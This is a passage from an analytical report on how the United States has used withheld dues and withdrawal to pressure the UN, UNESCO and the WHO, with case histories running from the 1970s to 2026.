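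The UN restrained its budget, but only temporarily. Its two-year budget was $2.608 billion for 1996–97, $2.532 billion for 1998–99 and $2.562 billion for 2000–01. After the main dispute ended, it rose to $2.891 billion for 2002–03 and $3.608 billion for 2004–05, an increase of 41 percent in four years. A weaker dollar and new political missions account for some of the increase, but the pattern suggests that the unpaid dues had been holding spending down.

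The harm to US influence is harder to measure. In 1996 the United States failed to win re-election to the UN's main advisory committee on budgets, where it had served since the organization's early years. It lost the seat while it was trying to cut UN spending. Many diplomats blamed the arrears, and some also blamed them for the loss of the US seat on the UN Commission on Human Rights in 2001. But both ballots were secret, and governments had other grievances with Washington.

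Allies openly resented the arrears. Malcolm Rifkind, the British foreign secretary, complained in 1995 that some members wanted "representation without taxation." Countries that supplied peacekeeping troops suffered more directly. When the UN ran short of cash for its regular budget, it borrowed from its peacekeeping accounts and then reimbursed those countries late. Many were poor, and none had any say over Congress's decisions.

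In January 2000 Helms argued before the Security Council that the UN existed to serve sovereign states and that its money came from taxpayers, whose representatives had a right to ask how it was spent. He said that Americans had also spent billions of dollars on military operations in support of UN resolutions, for which the UN gave them no credit. He warned that the United States would eventually leave if the UN tried to impose its authority on Americans without their consent. Many senators shared his concern about cost. In March 1998 the Senate had voted 90 to 10 to back his call for an immediate cut in the peacekeeping rate.

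His critics replied that dues were a treaty obligation. A member that paid only when it approved of the organization's conduct, they said, was claiming a right it would never grant to other members. European governments said that the United States should pay in full and without conditions. State Department officials argued more practically that the refusal to pay was making it harder for them to win further reforms.

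That practical argument turned out to be wrong about the ceiling. American diplomats won the cut while the United States was still deeply in debt, and their main offer was a promise to pay. The legal argument is stronger, and so is the concern about precedent, which bargaining theory also raises. In June 2005 the House voted 221 to 184 to withhold half of American dues unless the UN carried out at least 32 of 40 listed changes. The Bush administration objected that this would intrude on the president's authority over foreign affairs. The bill never became law, but the vote showed that many in Congress had concluded that withholding dues worked.

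### The cash crisis of 2025–26

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organizations, and his administration stopped most payments to the UN during the review. The review was supposed to take 180 days. In January 2026 it led to an order to leave 66 bodies, but many of the largest recipients of American money still did not know their status. For 2026 the president asked Congress for no money for the UN's regular budget or peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025).

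In the 1980s the United States had withheld money for particular programs, but this time it mostly refused or delayed payments in general. By the summer of 2026 the UN said that the United States owed it more than $4 billion. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported that only about $153 million of this was what Washington calls "policy-based withholdings", such as money for the Human Rights Council.

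In April 2026 the United States circulated two diplomatic notes listing nine reforms it wanted before it released more money, according to ThePrint's *US conditions for paying U.N. dues include China curbs* (2026). The list included a new pension system, fewer senior posts, less business-class travel and a 10 percent cut to long-running peacekeeping missions that Washington considered ineffective. The United States also asked the UN to stop China from giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a discretionary fund in the secretary-general's office. A UN spokesman replied that dues were a treaty obligation and that the secretary-general, António Guterres, was already carrying out major reforms.

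Guterres had launched those reforms, known as UN80, in March 2025. For 2026 he proposed cutting the regular budget by 15 percent. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January. The Congressional Research Service reports a 15 percent budget cut, but that appears to be the proposed figure. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, puts the actual cut at about 7 percent. This is consistent with the $270 million cut that Schaefer (2026) reported to a House subcommittee in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*.

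Even with smaller budgets, the UN was short of cash because it still could not collect what members owed. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse." At the start of February the United States owed $2.19 billion to the regular budget, more than 95 percent of all the money overdue. It paid about $160 million that month, and at the end of April it owed $2.04 billion, or 73 percent of unpaid regular dues.

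China owed $429 million at that point and Japan $152 million. China's debt was smaller than its bill for the year, about $690 million, so it looks more like late payment than accumulating arrears. But China pays a fifth of the budget, so a delay of several months can leave the UN unable to cover its costs. By 18 August, 129 of the 193 members had paid in full, but China had not. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blamed both the United States and China.

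On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the organization had no cash for the regular budget beyond August. The day before, the Assembly had overhauled the rule on crediting members with unspent money. According to his account in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN must now work out how much of any underspending was due to a lack of cash, and it returns only money that it has. Without the change, it would have given up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027 and about $900 million from peacekeeping in July.

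The change is a four-year trial, which Ramanathan compared to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repairs. It also makes withholding dues a weaker tactic, because an unpaid dollar no longer reduces the UN's income a second time through credits. The other members have thus made refusing an American demand slightly less costly for themselves.

On 4 August the State Department told Congress that it would pay $725 million, close to one year's regular dues. The money arrived in mid-September, a few days after $102 million for peacekeeping. A US official had said in August that any payments would depend on continued reform, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). The payment probably kept the UN from running out of money before the end of the year. Ronny Patz, a UN finance expert, had said that the UN would get through the year with a large payment,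 though without reserves.

But the total debt hardly changed, because new peacekeeping bills replaced what the United States had paid off. It owed $4.28 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping together at the end of April, and $4.26 billion at the end of September, after paying $827 million that month. Of the September total, $2.95 billion was for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

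The peacekeeping cap still adds to the debt, though it matters much less than it did in the 1990s. At 2026 rates, the gap between the UN's bill and the 25 percent that Congress allows is about $61 million a year, so most of the recent increase in the debt must come from other withholding and late payment.

Countries that send troops bear part of the burden, as they did in the 1990s. In July 2026, the Assembly cut the annual peacekeeping budget from about $5.4 billion to $5.1 billion. India, a large troop contributor, called peacekeeping finances "more worrisome" than the shortage in the regular budget, according to *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

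In October, Guterres proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2 percent below the level approved for 2026. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) noted that efficiency savings would not be enough to end the cash crisis. In November, *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted a Russian deputy foreign minister who complained that American debt was affecting the UN's work. The Soviet Union had itself been criticized for unpaid UN dues in 1964.

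### The American vote in January 2027

The September payments appear to have let the United States keep its vote for another year. In August, Eugene Chen, the former UN official who writes as casquebleu, warned that the country would probably lose its vote in January if it paid nothing beyond the $725 million. After the peacekeeping payment also arrived, a UN spokesman said that the United States no longer risked losing its vote under Article 19 in 2027, according to RYT9's *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026).

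The margin may be small. American dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping come to about $2.17 billion a year at 2026 rates, or a little over $4.3 billion for two years, and at the end of September the United States owed $4.26 billion. This comparison is rough because the official test uses the bills due in each of the two years, and further bills or payments could arrive before January. The UN, which has the exact figures, judged that the American vote was safe.

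Losing its General Assembly vote would embarrass the United States more than weaken it, since it would keep its Security Council veto. Schaefer, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute who favors financial pressure on the UN, told Congress that the Assembly was unlikely to grant an exemption.

Even so, the United States has twice paid when its arrears were close to the limit, in December 1999 and in September 2026. The administration did not immediately explain the 2026 payment, so the reason is uncertain, but the timing fits the wider pattern of governments paying just enough to stay under the limit.

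### How far the pressure caused the changes

The cut in the US share of the regular budget is the clearest success for financial pressure. Other governments had to pay more because of it, so they had little reason to propose it themselves, and they accepted it about a year after Congress wrote the figure of 22 percent into law. Their refusal to lower the US share of peacekeeping costs to 25 percent also suggests that they were bargaining under pressure, since they conceded only part of what Congress had asked for.

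Pressure probably contributed less to the management reforms of the 1990s. The UN set up an internal oversight office in 1994, and in 1997 Secretary-General Kofi Annan announced plans that included cutting 1,000 jobs. Both came before the Helms–Biden law, although Congress was already withholding money and its complaints were well known. Secretaries-general have also proposed large reforms every five or ten years, including when the United States was mostly paying its bills. In May 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress, found that the reforms had strengthened the UN's operations but had not yet met their overall objectives.

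For 2025–26, Schaefer credits American withholding with the $270 million budget cut, the loss of 2,900 posts, better oversight of building projects, and a 15 percent reduction in spending by peacekeeping missions. He argues that withholding has historically been the most effective way to impose restraint on the UN. He also thinks it needs to come with rewards, and he approved when the administration paid $684 million for peacekeeping after the Security Council backed an international force against gangs in Haiti. But he criticized the long review, saying that organizations that receive no money and no explanation have little idea what the United States wants from them.

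Some of these cuts would have happened even if nobody had given in to an American demand, because an organization that cannot pay its staff has to stop hiring and spend less. Withholding can therefore force cuts without persuading other governments to change their policy, and those cuts tend to fall on whatever is easiest to cut. More than 40 countries complained in December 2025 that the reductions fell too heavily on human rights work.

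Other members also had their own reform plans, often with different aims. China and a group of developing countries said that UN80 was not just about cutting budgets and staff, and wanted it to serve development. European Union governments supported the initiative but wanted to protect human rights and development alongside security. The Assembly then approved a budget cut about half as large as Guterres had proposed. American pressure may therefore have influenced the secretary-general, who had to keep the UN solvent, more than it influenced the member governments. This would fit Randall Stone's argument that powerful states often work through an organization's management and avoid its formal votes.

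Both sides of the American debate have reasons to describe the UN as responsive. In *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo* (2026), Yeo told Congress on behalf of the Better World Campaign, which supports the UN, that "the UN gets it." If that is true, it strengthens the case for paying, but Schaefer could equally take it as proof that withholding works. Two weeks earlier, in *Statement of Ambassador Michael Waltz* (2026), the American ambassador had told senators that he uses Congress in negotiations by telling UN officials "don't just listen to me", because the Senate is watching too.

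The American government has had trouble measuring the results. In January 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that the office responsible for UN reform had struggled to find practical ways to track its progress. But one congressional demand is easy to check. Congress's 2026 spending law required the State Department to get written agreements from international organizations giving American auditors timely access to their financial data. By June, when the United States owed the UN more than $4 billion, no UN body had signed one.

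## Case history: the United States leaves UNESCO three times

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) is a UN agency based in Paris, best known for its list of World Heritage sites. Its other work includes literacy, press freedom and ocean science. It has its own members, budget and constitution, so a government can leave it and stay in the UN. The United States helped found UNESCO in 1946 and has since announced three times that it would leave.

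Under UNESCO's constitution, an exit takes effect on 31 December of the year after the member gives notice. The wait ranges from about a year, for notice given in late December, to almost two, for notice given in January. The United States gave notice of its first exit in 1983, which some accounts mistake for the year it left.

| | First exit | Second exit | Third exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 1983 | October 2017 | July 2025 |
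| Takes effect | 31 December 1984 | 31 December 2018 | 31 December 2026 |
| US share of assessed budget | 25 percent | 22 percent, unpaid since 2011 | 22 percent |
| Main stated grievances | Politicization, threats to a free press, spending and management | Arrears, need for reform, bias against Israel | "Divisive" causes, the UN's development goals, Palestine's membership |
| Return | October 2003 | July 2023 | None so far |

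### Withholding over Israel in the 1970s

The first dispute over money came a decade before the first exit. In 1974 UNESCO's General Conference, where each member has one vote, adopted three resolutions condemning Israel. According to *UNESCO Membership* (Bite and McHugh, 2003), Congress responded by stopping all payments until the president certified that UNESCO was keeping to its educational, scientific and cultural purposes and had taken concrete steps to correct its political actions. In 1976 the United States paid $3,545,453, the minimum needed to keep its vote.

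Later that year the General Conference let Israel join its European regional group, which ended Israel's isolation in the organization. Although two resolutions condemning Israel stayed in force, President Ford certified that UNESCO had done enough, and by 1978 Congress had provided the rest of the money owed. The vague condition helped because it let the president accept a partial concession and restore funding.

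### The first exit

By the early 1980s the main quarrel was about the press. Developing countries complained that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news, entertainment and advertising, and that poor countries got bad coverage as a result. They called for a "new world information and communication order." Many Western governments agreed there was an imbalance but feared the proposed remedies. A 1976 draft declaration would have made states responsible for the international activities of all mass media under their jurisdiction, and other proposals involved licensing journalists.

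UNESCO never adopted the licensing proposals. Congress had passed a law that would have stopped American dues if UNESCO adopted them, but Western delegates were already firmly opposed, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed.

The Reagan administration also wanted UNESCO to stop increasing its spending. In 1983 the United States and five allies proposed a two-year budget of $360.6 million. The General Conference instead approved a Nordic compromise of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with only the United States opposed and 10 countries abstaining. The United States paid a quarter of the budget, so the difference would have cost it less than $2 million a year, but the vote showed how isolated it had become. A year earlier, according to the State Department, countries that paid 85 percent of the budget had opposed a planned increase or abstained, and the increase had passed anyway.

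Many American officials also blamed the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, for poor management and hostility to the United States. UNESCO spent a large part of its money at its Paris headquarters, and in one survey only 3 percent of staff thought promotions depended on merit.

The United States gave notice on 28 December 1983, and UNESCO had a year to persuade it to stay. Director-General M'Bow handed some of his power over appointments to an American subordinate and set up working groups on budgeting, management and duplicate programs. The Executive Board, the smaller body of member governments that supervises UNESCO between conferences, created a committee on reform and recommended a budget with no growth for 1986–87.

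The State Department judged that this was not enough. Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary responsible, complained that UNESCO had not cut the programs the United States objected to and that the recommended budget allowed for 2 percent growth. UNESCO had also refused American proposals to protect Western governments, which were in the minority. A panel appointed by the State Department found several concrete steps toward reform but no substantial change, and the United States left on schedule.

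Members made real concessions within a year, but the United States still left. One reason is that some of the American demands, especially the protections for the Western minority, would have taken away much of the majority's power. The administration may also have wanted to leave whatever UNESCO did. Leaving helped with the budget, because Congress had frozen total American contributions to the five largest international organizations. By cutting its final UNESCO payment to $25.4 million, the United States could pay the other four in full.

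Britain gave notice in December 1984. It acknowledged that UNESCO had made progress and listed nine areas where it wanted more, but it left at the end of 1985, as did Singapore. The departures of the United States, Britain and Singapore together cost UNESCO nearly 30 percent of its assessed income.

The United States lost its vote in the General Conference and its seat on the Executive Board. It sent observers to most of the important meetings and kept funding programs it liked. The State Department planned to channel the $47 million it saved each year through 18 other agencies. But when it asked the National Academy of Sciences about alternatives, the academy found no single replacement for UNESCO's scientific work and worried that programs would become fragmented. American scientific and educational groups later complained that the substitute programs were underfunded.

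### Reform and the return in 2003

Most of the changes the United States wanted came after it had left. Federico Mayor of Spain replaced M'Bow in 1987 and set out to reform the agency's management. In 1993 the General Accounting Office found that UNESCO's members, managers and staff had shown commitment to reform. That same year, the State Department recommended rejoining. In 1995 President Clinton wrote to Mayor that UNESCO had made great strides but the United States could not afford to rejoin.

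Koichiro Matsuura of Japan, who became director-general in 1999, went further. He dismissed all the special advisers, abolished half of the senior posts, and cut the staff by a quarter within a few years. President George W. Bush announced in September 2002 that the United States would return, in the same speech to the UN General Assembly in which he sought support against Iraq. The United States rejoined on 1 October 2003.

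*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) attributes the American return partly to UNESCO's reforms and partly to the search for international support over Iraq and terrorism. The timing supports the second explanation, since American officials had praised the reforms for almost a decade while the United States stayed out.

It is less clear how far the exit caused the reforms. Losing so much income must have encouraged thrift, and UNESCO had an obvious reason to make itself acceptable to the Americans. But the end of the Cold War also removed much of the ideological conflict. In 1988 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had already admitted that his country bore responsibility for an "exaggerated ideological approach" at UNESCO. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that had been one of UNESCO's harshest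 critics, noted in 2001 that the agency was much closer to American positions after 16 years without the United States than in 1984, but still thought membership was not worth the cost.

### The funding-cutoff laws and the admission of Palestine

In April 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) applied to join UNESCO as a state. Congress then passed two laws to discourage UN bodies from accepting such applications. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* quotes both. The first, enacted in 1990, bars US funding for the UN or any UN specialized agency that gives the PLO "the same standing as member states." The second, from 1994, bars contributions to any UN affiliate that grants full membership as a state to a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood." Neither law allowed the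 president to make an exception.

UNESCO's members postponed a decision on admitting Palestine for 22 years. The two US laws may have encouraged the delay, although it began before either existed. In October 2011 the Executive Board recommended admission by 40 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions. The General Conference approved it on 31 October by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. Admission required two thirds of the votes cast, so 40 of the abstaining members would have had to vote no to defeat it.

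The threat was extremely credible because everyone knew the penalty and President Obama could not waive it, though he wanted to keep paying. But for the threat to work, the penalty also had to hurt the other members more than conceding would. American dues came to nearly $80 million a year, and UNESCO had more than 190 members. Most of them paid very little and would lose only a small part of what the agency did for them. Many had strong political reasons to support Palestine, and no single government could expect its own vote to save the American money.

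The automatic penalty also left American diplomats with nothing to offer in negotiations. Before the vote, members could still avoid the cutoff by postponing it again. Afterward, nothing they were likely to do would restore the funding. Budget cuts or management reforms would not have lifted the ban, and the members were not going to expel Palestine a few months after admitting it. In the 1970s Ford could accept a partial concession, but Obama could only ask Congress to change the law. He requested money for UNESCO's dues and authority to waive the ban, but Congress did not grant the waiver authority.

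Susan Rice, then the American ambassador to the UN, told a House subcommittee in 2012 that the laws were meant to deter and could no longer do so at UNESCO. Supporters of the ban replied that waiving it would give Palestine a "green light" to join other UN agencies. This is a reasonable defense of an automatic penalty, because if Congress abandons a threat after it fails once, the threat will deter nobody the next time. Some experts also credit the laws with helping to keep Palestine out of the UN itself, though the American veto in the Security Council is a simpler explanation.

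### Arrears, a lost vote and the second exit

The cutoff left UNESCO $72 million short with two months of 2011 remaining. UNESCO reduced its 2012–13 budget by 29 percent, from $653 million to $465 million. The cut exceeded the American share of 22 percent, probably because UNESCO also had to cover the 2011 shortfall. It spent 73 percent less on staff missions and 70 percent less on consultants, and it left hundreds of posts vacant. An emergency fund had raised $75.1 million by late 2013, slightly less than one year of American dues.

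American priorities suffered too. After the vote, UNESCO's director-general, Irina Bokova, pointed out that American money supported independent media in Iraq, Tunisia and Egypt and was helping to teach thousands of Afghan police officers to read. Other donors paid for some of the work Washington valued most, but they often relied on field offices funded from the regular budget.

In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference under a rule in UNESCO's constitution much like Article 19. A member cannot vote if it owes more than its total dues for the current year and the year before. The United States has paid the UN when it came close to the limit there, but its own law forbade it to pay UNESCO. Other members also had less reason to shield it from the penalty than at the UN, because US payments had already stopped. The United States kept its seat and vote on the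 Executive Board.

The Trump administration announced the second exit on 12 October 2017, when American arrears had already passed half a billion dollars. The State Department cited the growing debt, the need for reform and what it considered bias against Israel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*. Leaving stopped the debt from growing by nearly $80 million a year, but it put little new pressure on UNESCO, which had gone without American dues for six years. Israel left at the same time.

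Leaving also did the United States less harm than its loss of a vote might suggest. Countries can belong to the World Heritage Convention without belonging to UNESCO, and in July 2019, six months after the United States left, the World Heritage Committee listed eight buildings by Frank Lloyd Wright. But the United States had no vote when UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence in 2021. With the United States gone, China became UNESCO's largest contributor. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, told The National (2025) that China had also increased its staff at the agency and used the agency to promote its Belt and Road infrastructure program.

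### The return in 2023

Concern about China helped bring the United States back. In December 2022 Congress gave the president authority to waive the funding ban for UNESCO, with the stated aim of countering Chinese influence. The Biden administration then proposed to rejoin, pay current dues, and clear the old debt in yearly installments, starting with a request to Congress for $150 million for 2024. On 30 June 2023 the members accepted the proposal by 132 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Palestine was still a member, so after almost twelve years Congress had dropped its penalty for UNESCO without getting the result it wanted.

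Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas add that the United States recognized improvements in UNESCO's management and finances and wanted a say in setting global standards. Azoulay, a former French culture minister who had led UNESCO since 2017, had also worked to calm disputes over the Middle East. The United States liked these changes, but the decisive change was probably in American politics.

The settlement was controversial in Washington. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023) put the arrears at $612 million and future dues at more than $75 million a year. Its Republican author complained that the State Department and UNESCO had promised a year earlier that the United States would not have to repay the full debt.

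### The third exit

Two years after the United States rejoined, the second Trump administration announced on 22 July 2025 that it would leave again. The White House objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its work on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and Palestine's membership (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025). Democratic administrations had also opposed Palestine's admission (Cottiero and Haggard, *Here We Go Again*, 2025).

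UNESCO seems to have had nothing to offer the United States. Members would not reverse the admission of Palestine, and almost all of them had endorsed the development goals. Azoulay denied that the agency was against Israel and cited its work on Holocaust education and antisemitism. She said that she had expected the decision and that UNESCO had prepared for it.

As of 5 December 2026, the United States was still a member, with less than four weeks of its notice period left. If it leaves on schedule, it may well return, since von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that leave an international organization later rejoin.

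### How much UNESCO still depends on American money

To show that UNESCO had prepared for the withdrawal, Azoulay mainly pointed out that the United States now provided only about 8 percent of its budget. That share was $75 million in dues out of a total of more than $900 million a year, which included voluntary contributions from governments and private donors. The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it* reported that these contributions had doubled under her leadership.

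The figure includes voluntary contributions, while the 22 percent that the United States used to pay was a share of the assessed budget alone. The United States still owed 22 percent of the assessed budget in 2025. In 2012 UNESCO recorded about $353 million in assessed contributions and $391 million in voluntary ones, so American dues of about $79 million would have been roughly a tenth of the total. By that measure, dependence on the United States fell only modestly between 2012 and 2025. It fell further from its level before the cutoff, because voluntary contributions did not exceed assessed ones until 2012.

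The assessed budget pays for much of UNESCO's permanent staff and for work that no donor has chosen to support. UNESCO has found no replacement for the American dues, and its members decided to spend less. They owe $342.7 million for 2026 but only $267.3 million for 2027, when the United States and Nicaragua will have left, according to an April 2026 budget paper from UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. Nicaragua gave notice in 2025 after UNESCO awarded a press freedom prize to a Nicaraguan newspaper. Its dues are tiny, so almost all of the $75.4 million difference is American.

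UNESCO also prepared for the possibility that the departing members would not pay for 2026, although they still owed dues for that year:

| Case | Assessed money for 2026–27 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stay and pay | About $685 million | None |
| Both leave after paying for 2026 | $610.0 million | 11 percent |
| Both leave without paying for 2026 | $534.6 million | 22 percent |

The members partly offset the loss with a one-time supplement of $31 million. Of this, $8 million came from advances that the two departing countries had made to UNESCO's working capital fund. The rest came from money left over in an account for management costs.

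In the worst case, for example, the oceanographic commission's funding from the regular budget would fall from $21.1 million in 2024–25 to $16.3 million in 2026–27. The commission planned to keep its staff, and staff costs would rise slightly, so the whole cut would fall on its activities. Their funding would drop from $9.0 million to $3.9 million, and the budget for activities in Africa would fall by about half. With its $500,000 share of the supplement, the commission aimed to help 194 coastal communities prepare for tsunamis, up from 180.

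Even so, UNESCO was in a better position than in 2011. It had more than a year to plan, and large programs funded by voluntary contributions could continue without American dues. Azoulay acknowledged that its resources would still shrink. France, which hosts the headquarters, declared its support (French Foreign Ministry, *United Nations*, 2025).

In *Review of management and administration*, an independent inspection for the UN system, Goitsemang (2025) was more cautious about UNESCO's finances. The inspection found that the agency could no longer operate without voluntary contributions, and that rigid budgeting and poor risk planning still limited its ability to absorb a financial shock. Diversifying its funding has also moved some of the leverage to other donors, who can stop paying without running up arrears.

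This preparation for the contributor's departure is the second of the two defenses that bargaining theory suggests, and UNESCO's experience shows how incomplete it can be. The agency can survive without the United States, so a threat to leave no longer puts its existence at risk, but it survives partly by doing less.

### Japan's delayed dues

The American cutoff made UNESCO's other large contributors more important. Japan's share of the assessed budget was nearly 10 percent in 2016, which made it the largest source of dues while the United States paid nothing.

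In October 2015 UNESCO added documents on the Nanjing Massacre, submitted by China, to its Memory of the World register, a list of historically important archives. In the massacre, Japanese troops killed large numbers of Chinese civilians and prisoners in 1937–38. The Japanese government disputed some of the documents and complained that it had no chance to take part in the decision, which was based on the advice of an expert committee. Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, said Japan might stop its contributions to UNESCO.

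Japan then held back its 2016 dues, about 3.85 billion yen, until December. It delayed payment again in 2017, while UNESCO was considering archives on the "comfort women" whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. Civic groups from several countries had nominated the archives. At the end of October UNESCO postponed the decision and called for dialogue between the parties, and Japan paid before the end of the year.

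In April 2021 the Executive Board changed the register's rules. Nominations now have to come through governments, and another member state can object. If one does, UNESCO does not list the documents until the states concerned agree, and their talks have no deadline. Any government can therefore block a nomination that embarrasses it, which makes the register somewhat less valuable as a historical record.

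Japan did not get everything it wanted, since the Nanjing documents are still on the register. Japanese officials avoided describing the late payments as a simple exchange for new rules, and UNESCO might have changed the procedure anyway because other governments also disliked political fights over the register. Still, Japan got much closer to its aim than the United States did over Palestine, without running up a lasting debt or losing its vote.

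Japan's demand was easier to meet. Japan wanted a procedural change that would protect every member from unwelcome nominations, while the United States wanted to keep out a state that 107 members had voted to admit. Japan's ministers could also release the money as soon as UNESCO made concessions. Each delay lasted less than a year, which gave UNESCO a reason to compromise while it could still get the money.

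## Case history: United States withdrawal from the World Health Organization, 2020 and 2025–26

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN agency for health, based in Geneva. It tracks outbreaks, sets international standards and helps poorer countries run health programs. Its members meet each May in the World Health Assembly, where every country has one vote, and a 34-member Executive Board advises the Assembly. President Trump has twice given notice that the United States would leave, in 2020 and in 2025. President Biden canceled the first notice. The US government considers the second exit complete, but the WHO's members have not accepted it.

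### The right to leave that Congress wrote in 1948

The WHO's constitution, like the UN Charter, has no withdrawal clause. Steven Solomon, the WHO's principal legal officer, said the drafters left it out because they thought a truly universal organization would make the world safer (quoted in Jerving, 2026, *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?*).

The United States is the only member of the World Health Organization to have negotiated a right to leave. When Congress approved membership in June 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year." President Truman enclosed this text when he accepted the WHO constitution. *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* recounts that the first World Health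 Assembly unanimously recognized his acceptance as valid on 2 July 1948.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the United States must pay, because the "current fiscal year" could be the year in which it gives notice or the year in which it leaves. It is also unclear whether the United States must pay before it leaves, or could leave first and still owe the money. Separately, Congress authorized withdrawal but did not say whether a president could decide on it alone, a question of American law that the Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)* (2025) discusses.

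Seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950 without a right to withdraw. The WHO refused to accept their departure and treated them as inactive members, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. They returned a few years later without reapplying and paid only a fraction of their missed dues. These terms made it easy to return but also made leaving cheaper.

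### The notice of 2020

In April 2020 Trump suspended American funding, accusing the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and deferring to China. On 18 May he wrote to the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, threatening to make the freeze permanent and reconsider American membership unless the organization committed to major improvements within 30 days. He demanded that the WHO show its independence from China but listed no specific reforms.

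On 29 May, eleven days into the 30-day period, Trump announced that the United States was ending its relationship with the WHO. Even a director-general willing to meet the demand would have had only those eleven days to work out what it required. On 6 July the administration gave formal notice of withdrawal, to take effect a year later.

Biden won the election in November and retracted the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), an analysis by an American health policy research group, reports that the United States paid less than its full dues in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, then paid extra in 2021 towards its arrears. It also reports that US voluntary contributions rose from $105 million in fiscal 2020 to $694 million in fiscal 2022.

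The health law professor Lawrence Gostin told Jerving that Biden's staff later felt the WHO's leaders had not rewarded him with meaningful reforms. But Biden had canceled the withdrawal notice without conditions, so the other members did not have to offer anything to keep the United States in.

### Why the WHO depended on a few donors

The United States gave $1.284 billion to the WHO in 2022–23, more than any other donor and 15.6 percent of the WHO's revenue. Only about a fifth of the money was dues. The rest was voluntary, so the United States could stop giving it at any time.

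Most of the WHO's other income was just as insecure. KFF reports that voluntary contributions came to $5.9 billion in 2024–25, or 83 percent of revenue. Donors earmarked much of this money, so the WHO could not freely move it from a well-funded program to one that had lost its main donor.

The WHO had long complained about inflexible funding, and the first American withdrawal notice showed how suddenly its largest donor could leave. In 2022 the members, including the United States, agreed to raise dues in steps to cover half of the base budget by about 2030. The base budget pays for the WHO's core programs and excludes emergency operations and polio eradication. The first step, a 20 percent increase, came in the 2024–25 budget.

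In 2024 the WHO also asked donors to pledge voluntary contributions several years ahead. It sought $7 billion for 2025–28 and had raised $3.8 billion by March 2026. The Biden administration announced no new pledge. Despite four years of warning, the WHO had completed only one step of its main reform when Trump returned to office.

### The order of January 2025

Trump signed the second withdrawal order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It stopped future American funding, recalled government staff working with the WHO, and directed officials to find other partners to take over the organization's work. It also ended American participation in talks on a new pandemic agreement. The United States gave formal notice two days later.

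| | 2020–21 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding stopped | April 2020 | January 2025 |
| Demand | Major improvements within 30 days | No stated reform that would stop the exit |
| Formal notice | 6 July 2020 | 22 January 2025 |
| Planned exit date | 6 July 2021 | 22 January 2026 |
| Time left in the president's term at notice | About six months | Four years |
| Result | Biden retracted the notice | United States declared that it had left |

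The one-year notice period saved American membership the first time because an election fell within it. The notice given in 2025 ran entirely within Trump's term, so the WHO could only hope he would change his mind, and Tedros appealed to him more than once to do so.

### The American case and the replies

When the notice period ended, the administration said it was leaving because the WHO had mishandled COVID-19, had failed to adopt urgently needed reforms, and could not show that it was independent of political influence from its members (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told the Assembly in May 2025 that the organization was "mired in bureaucratic bloat" and beholden to China.

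WHO (2026) replied that it had acted quickly and shared what it knew. It said it asked China for more information as soon as it learned of the first cases, on 31 December 2019. When Tedros declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, fewer than 100 cases and no deaths had been reported outside China. The WHO also said it had never recommended lockdowns or mask and vaccine mandates. This answers only some of the charges. An independent panel set up at the Assembly's request concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier.

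Trump's 2025 order also objected that China paid the WHO nearly 90 percent less than the United States despite having a much larger population. Most of that gap came from voluntary contributions, which the United States could have cut without leaving. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) shows a smaller difference in dues, with the United States owing 22 percent of the total in 2025 and China 15.3 percent. China's share was about to rise to 20 percent, because the WHO follows the UN's scale of assessments and the General Assembly had approved a new scale in December 2024, before Trump took office.

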